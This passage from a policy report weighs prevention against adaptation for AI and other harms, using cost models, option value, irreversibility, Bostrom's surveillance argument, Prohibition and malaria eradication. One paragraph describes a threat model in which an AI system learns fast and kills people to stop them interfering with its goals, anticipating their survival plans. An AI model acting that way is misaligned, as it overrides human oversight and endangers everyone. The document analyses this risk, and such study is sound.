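where y is the best adaptation budget in the absence of prevention. One possible reason is that prevention hardly works, which is the claim that nobody can reduce the harm by much. But the condition can also hold for prevention that works well, if the harm is small or adaptation has already removed most of it. In that case it would be wrong to call the harm unpreventable. Preventing it is just a poor use of money.

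Even for the largest harms, the best amount to spend on prevention can be zero, but it can also be a large share of GDP. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a similar model to the risk that AI kills everyone, a loss to which nobody could adapt. In the central case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Even with these pessimistic assumptions about prevention, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on it, because Jones values each American life at the $10 million that government agencies typically use. The calculation places no value on future generations.

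Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. According to Gilson (2026), the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the scenarios, where the risk was negligible or the effort ineffective. So deciding how much to spend requires some estimate of what the spending would achieve, as well as of how much is at stake.

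### A worked example

Suppose the banks in a small country face a 50 percent chance that criminals will use AI to defraud their customers of $100 million. Prosecuting the gangs, which is prevention, would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 30 percent. Holding large transfers for a day, which is adaptation, would cost $10 million and let the banks recover half of any stolen money. The figures are invented, and the table gives total expected costs in millions of dollars.

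| Choice | If the loss is 100 | If the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 500 |
| Prevention only | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 + 300 = 320 |
| Adaptation only | 10 + 25 = 35 | 10 + 250 = 260 |
| Both | 30 + 15 = 45 | 30 + 150 = 180 |

With a loss of 100, prevention by itself only breaks even. Once the banks delay transfers, adding prevention costs 20 but lowers the expected loss by only 10, from 25 to 15. The banks should therefore delay transfers without also paying for prevention.

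With a loss of 1,000, prevention still costs 20 but now saves 100 on top of what adaptation saves. Adaptation alone still costs less in total than prevention alone, 260 against 320, but the country does best to pay for both. People who argue about whether to prevent a harm or adapt to it can miss this, because prevention can be worth paying for even when adaptation is the better buy.

At these prices, neither measure is worth buying for a loss below 40. Between 40 and 200 the banks should only adapt, and above 200 the country should do both. Prevention alone is never the best choice here because adaptation is so cheap. If delaying transfers cost 200 with the same benefit, prevention alone would be best for a loss of 1,000.

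### When prevention may fail

So far the prosecutions have always worked. Suppose instead that they may achieve nothing, perhaps because the gangs live in countries that refuse to extradite them, and that the government has to spend the 20 before it finds out. They are worth attempting if the chance of success is greater than

cost of prevention ÷ (reduction in the chance of harm if it works × size of the loss)

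Adaptation reduces a loss of 1,000 to 500. Successful prosecutions cut the chance of the loss by 20 percentage points, which is worth 100, so an attempt costing 20 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If the thieves move the money where no bank can recover it, adaptation is impossible, the full 1,000 is at stake, and the break-even chance falls to 10 percent. An official who thinks the prosecutions have a 25 percent chance of success should fund them in either case. With a loss of 100 and adaptation in place, even certain success would not justify the cost.

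This calculation assumes that a failed attempt wastes its budget but does no other damage. Enforcement can have harmful side effects, which raise the chance of success needed to break even. An attempt can also have option value (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known), which lowers the chance needed.

Average costs also don't show how badly off someone can end up. Peter describes a person with 200 who has a 65 percent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35 percent. The expected cost is 65 either way. But someone who pays and still suffers the loss has only 70 left, rather than the 100 they would have had without paying. People who particularly dislike very bad outcomes may therefore choose not to pay, and economists have found that greater risk aversion can lead to less prevention.

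Adaptation helps when prevention fails. If the government pays only for prosecutions and the banks' customers still lose 1,000, the total cost is 1,020. Adding the transfer delay lowers the total to 530. This is a good reason to arrange the adaptation first, even for a harm that is worth trying to prevent.

### When half an effort buys nothing

The conditions for the best budgets assume that each extra dollar adds a little benefit, but some prevention does nothing until it is nearly complete. Suppose the gangs can work equally well from any of ten countries, and each country's agreement to join the prosecutions costs 2. Nine agreements cost 18 and have no effect, because the gangs move to the tenth country. The tenth agreement lowers the chance of fraud from 50 to 30 percent.

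For a loss of 1,000 with adaptation in place, the expected cost is 260 with no agreements, 278 with nine and 180 with all ten. A government that drops one of the ten agreements to save money therefore gets the worst of these three results. If it tests prevention with only one or two agreements, it will see no benefit and may conclude that prevention is hopeless.

The condition for a zero budget gives the wrong answer here. It holds because the first dollar buys nothing, but spending 20 would save 100. Where there are thresholds, one has to compare complete programmes rather than the effect of the next dollar. Peter (2025) warns in *The Self-Protection Problem* that even in the simplest standard model, where the decision-maker may dislike risk, the benefit curve need not have a single peak. A budget that no small change would improve may therefore still be far from the best one.

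A rule of thumb from computer security can also fail when protection works only above a certain level of spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on protection, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. But suppose a measure eliminates an expected loss of 50 if the firm spends 40, and does nothing if it spends 20. The firm should then spend the 40, which is 80 percent of the expected loss.

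A badly chosen target can create a threshold too. Chong considers an organisation that judges itself by Value-at-Risk, the loss it can expect not to exceed with, say, 95 percent confidence. By that measure, a 4 percent chance of losing 1,000 counts as zero. The organisation's best strategy is to do nothing, to buy just enough prevention to get the chance down to 5 percent, or to buy only adaptation, but never to combine prevention with adaptation. If it used the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes instead, combining them could be best. A regulator who only requires AI companies to keep the chance of a disaster below some level would give them no reason to make the disaster smaller.

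### Opponents who respond

The model treats p(x) as fixed, like the chance that a river will rise above a wall of a given height, but criminals respond to what defenders do. One response is displacement, the movement of a blocked activity to another method, place or product. If the prosecutions lower the chance of a major fraud by 20 points at home but raise it by 15 points in a neighbouring country with the same amount at stake, the net reduction across the two countries is only 5 points. With a loss of 1,000 and adaptation in both places, that reduction is worth 25. The home government sees a benefit of 100, so it may spend far too much.

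Opponents also learn. For example, people have built humanizers to get AI text past detectors. An estimate of p(x) from a measure's first year may therefore be too optimistic. Adaptation has the same weakness, though perhaps less so. If banks delay only large transfers, thieves will make many small ones.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

Banks have years of data on fraud, but nobody has comparable data on the worst harms from advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that many proposed regulations require companies to assess such risks, although rigorous methods for quantifying them are missing.

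Expert opinion is a poor guide to the probability of an AI harm. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The AI models agreed much more closely, at around 10 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence for that figure, since developers train the models on much of the same text.

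Disagreement about how likely an AI harm is matters less for prevention than it seems to. For a given loss, the value of prevention depends on how far it lowers the chance of harm, so going from 70 to 65 percent is worth as much as going from 10 to 5. Adaptation is worth more when the harm is more likely, because it reduces losses only if the harm happens. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about an AI harm therefore has a reason to spend more on adaptation, where adaptation is possible. They have a reason to spend less on prevention only if they also come to think that prevention won't work.

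A few researchers have tried to estimate the reduction directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely 24 AI risks were to have catastrophic results by 2030, first under business as usual and then with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them. For AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend), those efforts lowered the estimate by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. None of the risks fell below 5 percent. These are opinions about efforts of every kind, including adaptation, and the results don't show whether a large drop means that a risk was easier to reduce or only that it started out worse.

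An analyst can also work backwards from a programme's cost to the reduction in risk that would justify it. In the fraud example, with 500 at stake after adaptation, a programme costing 20 has to lower the chance of harm by 4 percentage points on average to pay for itself. People who disagree widely about the probability of the harm may still agree on whether a particular programme would lower it that much.

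### Losses that fall on someone else

The formula adds up everyone's costs, but the person who decides usually bears only some of them. Suppose the company whose AI model the fraudsters use could achieve the same reduction as the prosecutions, for the same 20, by restricting access to the model. Suppose also that the company would bear 5 percent of a loss of 1,000 and that nobody can adapt. The restriction would save society 200 but save the company only 10, so the company refuses. It will act on its own only if it expects to bear more than 10 percent of the loss.

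*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models the same problem among firms that install AI systems. Each owner considers the damage the firm's own AI may do to the firm, but treats the risk to the whole economy as given, since one firm hardly changes it. Every owner therefore ignores their own firm's small contribution to that risk, and these contributions can add up to a large one.

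Insurance can make the problem better or worse. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) studied people whose losses can spread to others, as when an intruder uses one company's network to get into another's. When these people can't coordinate, they spend too little on protection because part of the benefit goes to others. The researchers found that limiting insurance cover, for instance by making policyholders pay the first part of a loss, partly corrects this.

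The cost of adaptation can also fall on other people. In the fraud example, the banks pay for the delay and their customers wait for their money, while the AI company pays nothing. A company in that position has an incentive to say society should adapt, even when restricting the model would be cheaper overall.

Some losses can't be included in this calculation. Cook and Graham observed that Ehrlich and Becker's theory deals with goods that a market can value, and that there was no similar theory for unique or irreplaceable things. If a victim of theft recovers half the money, that half keeps its value and a bank can repay the rest, but the loss of something irreplaceable can't be halved in this way.

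## When the harm cannot be undone

The cost model compares harms by the size of the loss and leaves out whether people can correct the mistake. When people argue for preventing an AI harm instead of adapting to it, their main reason is often that it can't be undone.

### Three degrees of irreversibility

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He thinks it is more useful to ask what it would cost to restore the earlier situation. Reversibility then becomes a matter of degree, and three degrees are enough for AI harms.

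A harm is recoverable at a cost if people can put things back roughly as they were, or compensate the victims, at a price society can afford. An example is a break-in after which a company restores its files from a backup. A harm is permanent but bounded if nobody can undo it and society still carries on. Deaths are permanent, and so is the theft of a weapon design, because the thief keeps a copy. A harm is final if it leaves nobody able to recover or permanently takes away people's power to change course. Human extinction would be final, and so would a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow.

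How irreversible a harm is depends on who suffers it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes endurable risks from terminal ones for a person, a community and all of humanity. A lifetime in prison is terminal for the prisoner and genocide is terminal for a people, though humanity survives both. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

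Permanence alone doesn't make a harm serious. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible and calls for no special precautions. American courts likewise require anyone seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity while a case is going on, to show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious.

Sunstein adds that money can be the wrong measure of a unique loss, such as the extinction of a species, so even a large payment may not make a permanent harm recoverable.

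### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by the economist Claude Henry showed that ordinary calculations leave out one loss from an irreversible choice, which is the chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher imagined a government deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. If the forest stays standing this year, loggers can still cut it down next year, but nobody can bring it back once it is gone.

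To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose a government must decide whether a company may publish the weights of a new AI model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Publication has an 80 percent chance of bringing society a net benefit of 10 and a 20 percent chance of doing net damage of 30. The government can also wait a year, at a loss of 1, and by then tests will have shown whether publication would be beneficial or harmful.

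| Choice | If publication is beneficial (80%) | If it is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | +10 | −30 | +2 |
| Wait, then permit only if beneficial | +9 | −1 | +7 |
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting has an expected value of 7, because the government gives up 1 either way and avoids any chance of losing 30. Permitting publication at once has an expected value of only 8 − 6 = 2. That is still better than never permitting it, so a comparison of costs and benefits that leaves out waiting favours publication.

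Economists use "option value" for two different numbers here, as Traeger explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). One is the value of what the government learns while it waits. If it waited and learned nothing, it would publish anyway and could expect 1. With the test results it can expect 7, so the learning is worth 6. The other is the net advantage of waiting over acting at once, which is 7 − 2 = 5.

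Both numbers depend on learning from the tests. The OECD lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If a year of tests would reveal nothing, the government should permit publication now and save the 1. But even weak tests can justify waiting. If they detected only one harmful model in five and never flagged a safe one, waiting would be worth 2.2, slightly more than permitting publication now.

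Waiting also loses its advantage if the government can easily reverse its decision. Suppose the company keeps the weights private and offers the model through its own servers, with the same benefits. If trouble appears, the company withdraws the model, which limits the damage to 4. Going ahead is then worth 8 − 0.8 = 7.2, a little more than waiting. Option value favours whichever choice people can reverse, which here is a release the company controls.

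The theory has limits even where its conditions hold. Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with all-or-nothing choices, or with benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of a project. Many real decisions are about how much to permit, and in those cases the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

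### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The government in the example learns by waiting, but the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies learn mostly by acting. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means dealing with dangers once they have appeared and learning from them how to come back in better shape.

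Wildavsky's case for resilience begins with how much anticipation requires people to know. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that people have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and which remedy will stop it without making things worse. They seldom know all of this about a new technology. Resilience requires much less foresight, because a society builds up resources such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which help against many dangers, including ones nobody predicted. For example, a good hospital is useful in any epidemic, but a vaccine is wasted if the disease it targets never arrives.

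Prevention can use up resources that would otherwise protect people. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote a calculation by Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old manufacturing worker about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. Safety rules that make people poorer may therefore cause more deaths than they prevent. A ban also prevents the small accidents from which engineers would have learned to avoid large ones.

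This is a strong argument for harms that are recoverable, and for many that are permanent but bounded. No one could undo a road death, but after thousands of them car makers and governments learned how to make driving safer. The argument depends on there being a next time. Wildavsky recognised this, and the book accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, people would have to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

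*Existential Risks* argues that humanity cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience when the harm is an existential catastrophe, because afterwards either nobody is left or the survivors can no longer put things right. Bostrom also doubts that existing institutions and instincts are much help, because people developed them through long experience of wars, epidemics and accidents that humanity as a whole always survived.

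The first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, is an early case. Some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could safely test this, so the decision rested on physicists' theoretical calculations. Their report, dated 1946, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction to spread, but described the argument as complex and short of experimental support, and recommended further work. Bostrom writes that scientists now know the disaster was physically impossible.

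So trial and error cannot protect anyone from a final harm, but anticipation may not either. Wildavsky's complaint that people lack the knowledge to anticipate harms applies even more strongly to an event that has never happened. People can sometimes learn from milder versions, for example by using small meteor impacts to estimate the chance of a very large one. But Bostrom finds no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

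### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone, because something stops them on the way. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. This is a narrower meaning of resilience than the usual one. The risk of extinction from a given cause is

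p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once a catastrophe has begun, and e is the chance that resilience fails once the catastrophe is global.

Suppose c is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 10 percent. The risk of extinction is then 1 percent. Halving any one of the three chances halves the risk to 0.5 percent, and halving all of them reduces it to 0.125 percent. But cutting e by 5 percentage points halves the total risk, while cutting c by 5 points reduces it by only a quarter. A government should therefore spend its money where the next halving costs least. As the cheap improvements in one layer run out, another layer becomes a better use of money, so a large budget should normally be spread across all three.

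The exception is a layer where the chance of failure is close to 100 percent and nobody can do much to lower it. A large asteroid hitting the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe immediately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending money on "futile responses" in that case. The money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies in case one hits.

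They also apply the model to an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. The damage could grow in one large jump, leaving few opportunities to respond. A deliberate agent could also anticipate people's plans to survive. If both g and e are close to 1 for these reasons, prevention has to provide nearly all the protection against such a loss of control. The scenario is speculative, and someone who thinks the damage would grow slowly has reason to put more money into response.

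Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model how the layers affect one another. They give the example of traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. One event can weaken every layer at once, as when a regional war makes governments less willing to cooperate on anything. The formula also covers only extinction. It has no term for a tyranny that people survive but can never remove, and strong preventive measures might help to create one.

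### Precautions that cannot be undone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most ambitious argument for preventive power. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because their materials are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

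Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Civilisation counts as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

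Deterrence would fail against a weapon that anyone could make. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. States would need to watch everyone to stop them all. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Some vulnerabilities would also require a form of global government, because a single state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone.

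A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

The risk of permanent harm is a reason for such a system, but also a reason against it, because the system itself might be impossible to get rid of. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if no one intends to turn the key. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. That could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently limit what humanity could become.

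Bostrom replies that the designers could divide control, so that the system runs only when several independent parties agree. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* leaves its central hypothesis open and makes no overall judgement on whether the powers would be worth having.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. The lack of data has limited force as an objection, because the hypothesis concerns an invention unlike earlier ones. His more serious worry is that unlikely but extreme scenarios can support either more government or less, and may be very hard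 to weigh against each other.

Option value is one reason to favour measures that people can later withdraw. Bostrom lists several, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would protect against fewer dangers than worldwide surveillance, but a government could repeal them if they proved useless or oppressive.

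Sunstein argues that societies deciding on precautions usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting greenhouse gas emissions means buying equipment whose cost nobody can recover, and it may lead countries to build nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks of their own. Likewise, if a government delays an AI model that would have helped researchers find a drug, some patients will die in the meantime. Sunstein concludes that trying to take precautions against everything would be paralysing, because it would rule out every course of action, including doing nothing.

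But losses can be equally permanent and still differ enormously in size. Money wasted on an unnecessary precaution is a bounded loss, unlike extinction. A rule leads to paralysis only if it forbids all irreversible losses, however small. Sunstein accepts that we have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, and thinks the comparison justifies spending more on cutting emissions in the case of climate change. Comparing sizes is much less helpful for worldwide surveillance, where the possible losses on both sides are final.

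### Who has to prove what

The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lowers the standard of evidence for acting but still requires that the measures be worth their cost. Some versions of the precautionary principle also require whoever introduces a risky technology to prove that it is safe. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that the principle assumes a regulation does more good than harm, which its supporters ought to prove. Even Bostrom warns in *Existential Risks* that strict rules about the burden of proof "can easily become unreasonably simplistic".

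Option value supports a more modest shift in the burden of proof. Anyone who proposes an irrevocable step should show that it is better than waiting, as well as better than never taking it. In the example, publishing the weights had a positive expected value but was still the wrong choice. The worse and more permanent the possible harm, the weaker the evidence needed to justify a delay that does little harm. When people can easily repair the harm, it makes more sense to go ahead and correct mistakes, and whoever wants a restriction should have to justify it.

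People who ask for preventive powers that nobody could later take away should show that a weaker or temporary measure would not be enough. Fear of an irreversible harm does not excuse them from this, because they are also proposing something irreversible.

Because an irreversible harm is a larger loss, trying to prevent it can be worthwhile even at a lower chance of success. But an attempt that cannot reduce the risk at all is worth nothing, however large the loss.

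The government deciding about the model weights might face this problem if another developer could publish an equally capable model during the year. If that were certain to happen, the world would bear the same risk anyway, so waiting would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 from acting at once. If the chance were 50 percent, waiting would be worth 4, twice as much as acting at once. Delay would stop being worthwhile only if the chance rose above about 83 percent, so an official who opposes it for this reason would need to show that publication is that likely.

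If prevention is hopeless, the layered model implies that effort should go into response and resilience, provided that either can still reduce the risk. If neither can, the money is better spent looking for an untried method.

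## The costs of failed prevention and of giving up too early

The calculation for the fraud prosecutions left out any harm that a failed attempt does beyond wasting its budget. If an attempt costs C, saves B when it works and does extra damage D when it fails, it breaks even when the chance of success is

(C + D) ÷ (B + D)

An attempt that costs 20 and saves 100 if it succeeds breaks even at a 20 percent chance of success. If a failed attempt also does damage of 20, perhaps because banks freeze innocent customers' accounts, the break-even chance rises to 33 percent. The official who gave the prosecutions a 25 percent chance of success should then turn them down.

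The opposite mistake is to abandon prevention that would have worked. The harm then continues until someone notices the mistake, and starting again means paying to replace the lost staff and equipment.

### How failed prevention does damage

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Enforcement spending | Budgets for police, courts and inspectors, plus any tax revenue lost |
| Burdens on legitimate users | Rates of false accusation, delays, and lawful activity that people give up |
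| Displacement to worse forms | Deaths or losses from the substitutes, compared between places with and without the ban |
| False security | Precautions that people drop because they think the harm is under control |
| Neglected adaptation | Money, staff and research for treatment and recovery, before and after the attempt |

Most of what a government spends on failed prevention appears in its accounts. That spending may keep growing, for example if states try to stop AI capabilities from spreading while the capabilities become cheaper to copy. The other losses are easier to miss because they fall on people outside the programme. A university's accounts show what it paid for an AI-text detector, for example, but not the harm to a falsely accused student.

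### Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol, though not drinking it. Prohibition is the best-known example of a failed ban. The evidence is more complicated than the popular account, in which Americans drank as much as ever and gangsters got rich. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) write in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that there is "shockingly little research" on what the policy achieved.

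Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so researchers have to infer how much people drank during Prohibition from the effects of drinking. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. It stayed there immediately after repeal and only later returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

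Drinking did not jump at repeal, which may mean that the ban had stopped holding consumption down by the end, or that people had grown used to drinking less. The Depression also left them with less to spend. Cigarette consumption, which no law restricted, fell by roughly 15 percent per person between 1929 and 1933. But the fall in drinking was much larger and lasted much longer. Jacks and colleagues report that recorded consumption per person in 1934 was 37 percent of its 1910 peak, and that Americans did not pass that peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably excludes alcohol that bootleggers were still selling.

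Critics of Prohibition give lower estimates of how much it reduced drinking. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites a fall of 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30 and calls it "not very significant". Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban may even have increased drinking. One explanation Miron offers is that prices hardly rose, because illegal sellers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. Jacks and colleagues, however, cite historians who put the price at five times its old level or more. Still, even a 20 percent fall after a decade of evasion would count as a success for many public health measures.

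The ban also pushed drinkers towards more dangerous alcohol. Once legal stocks ran out, bootleggers sold impure home-made spirits and wood alcohol (methanol), which is poisonous. They also bought industrial alcohol and redistilled it to make it drinkable. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add much more methanol, which redistilling barely removes. People kept drinking it, and many died. Older estimates of deaths range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year.

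Jacks and colleagues produced a firmer figure by comparing cities that allowed alcohol sales soon after Prohibition ended in 1933 with cities that stayed dry, using changes in their death rates up to 1936. In cities that allowed sales, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent, equivalent to 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year. The records do not separate poisonings from other accidents, such as lightning strikes. But more drinking should have caused more falls and drownings, so safer alcohol is the most plausible reason for the drop.

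Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that after repeal, infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in counties that allowed alcohol sales and by 4.7 percent in dry counties next to them. They attribute up to 26,960 infant deaths to repeal, or about 4,500 a year if spread evenly over 1934 to 1939. They conclude that repeal probably made public health worse in the short run, despite the end of the poisonings. *The longevity of dry laws* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) reports that among people who reached old age, those born under dry laws lived about two months longer on average. The researchers attribute this to less exposure to alcohol in the womb.

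The claim that Prohibition halved deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, is much weaker. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, point out that the rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low by 1919, before the national ban took effect. They estimate that the national ban reduced the rate by 10 to 20 percent, and they found that earlier state bans had little effect. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, corrected for when states began to enforce their laws and for counties that were already dry. They found that state bans significantly reduced mortality, counting accidents and other alcohol-related deaths as well as disease.

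Researchers also disagree about whether prohibition increases violence. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* finds that the national homicide rate rose when the government enforced its bans on drugs and alcohol more strictly, and argues that enforcement was the cause. Illegal traders cannot sue each other, so some settle disputes by force. But many other national changes at the time could also explain the rise. Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that murder rates did not rise on average. Owens explained in LSE's *Evidence from prohibition* (2014) that this result is compatible with stories of violent bootleggers, because a fall in drunken killings roughly cancelled out any extra killings over the illegal trade.

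The balance may also have changed over time. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) found that state bans reduced homicides in cities immediately after enforcement began but had no measurable effect after three years. Together with the rebound in drinking, this suggests that Prohibition worked best at the start, so someone who judged it in 1921 would have been too optimistic.

Prohibition cost governments tax revenue as well as money for policing. Alcohol had supplied about 15 percent of government revenue before 1920. When the Depression cut other revenue, legal alcohol became an attractive source of it, and some of the richest Americans financed the campaign for repeal because they feared higher taxes on income and wealth. Millions of moderate drinkers had also lost a legal pleasure. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission on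 alcoholism as saying that many Americans saw the ban as "an intolerable abridgement of personal freedom."

Prohibition therefore suggests that a ban on a popular product can substantially reduce a harm and still impose burdens that voters won't accept. It is poor evidence that such a ban cannot reduce use. The reaction against Prohibition also did harm, because Americans generally ignored alcohol-related problems from the 1930s through the 1960s. They had given up on prohibiting alcohol without putting much in its place, which is neglect rather than acceptance as this report uses the term.

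### Malaria and the cost of stopping

In 1955 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to eradicate malaria, and in 1969 they conceded that this was not feasible everywhere in the short term. The campaign was partly a hopeless effort that went on too long and partly a promising one that ended too soon, though people often describe it as just one or the other.

The plan depended on DDT, an insecticide that workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses to kill mosquitoes resting there. Earlier insecticides had to be reapplied every week, but DDT lasted six months to a year, so spraying teams could cover large rural areas. If they interrupted transmission for long enough, the parasite would die out and the spraying could stop. Supporters of DDT wanted to act quickly because mosquitoes in Greece had already become resistant to it in 1951.

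*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that critics raised serious doubts about the programme from the beginning. Nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and many countries lacked the roads and health services it needed. If spraying had to stop halfway, people who had lost their immunity would be in greater danger than before it began.

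The organisers nevertheless assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed, and this false security led them to neglect adaptation worldwide. They dropped older measures such as draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first even considered antimalarial drugs unnecessary. International money went only to countries that adopted the official goal and methods. Support for research shrank, and because malaria seemed about to disappear, so did the training of specialists.

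The campaign still had considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich places, according to *The Global Health System*. Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, seemed to be another success. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* reports that malaria cases fell from 91,990 in 1953 to 17 in 1963. Only six of those 17 people had caught the disease in the country, according to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*.

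The government then disbanded many of its spraying teams. This was meant to save money and, according to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, to keep mosquitoes from becoming resistant to DDT, which was a reasonable aim. But the government let surveillance slip at the same time. Infections began to rise, and in 1967 and 1968 the country had an epidemic of more than 500,000 cases. When the spraying teams returned, resistance had made DDT ineffective.

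Sri Lanka had relaxed its malaria control because it thought it had nearly won, not because it thought the goal was hopeless. The damage was still the kind that giving up too early causes, and officials could have foreseen it. Nájera and colleagues write that the surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration. The country's doctors had also known for 30 years that malaria epidemics came back periodically, and the epidemic of 1934–35 had killed 80,000 people.

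When the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, reconsidered malaria eradication in 1969, it had plenty of evidence against the existing plan. Resistance to the drug chloroquine had been confirmed in 1960, mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding sprayed surfaces, and a growing number of areas had gone back to full spraying. The United States, which had supplied over 85 percent of the special eradication fund, had stopped contributing in 1963. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes elimination in Africa as impossible with the tools of the time.

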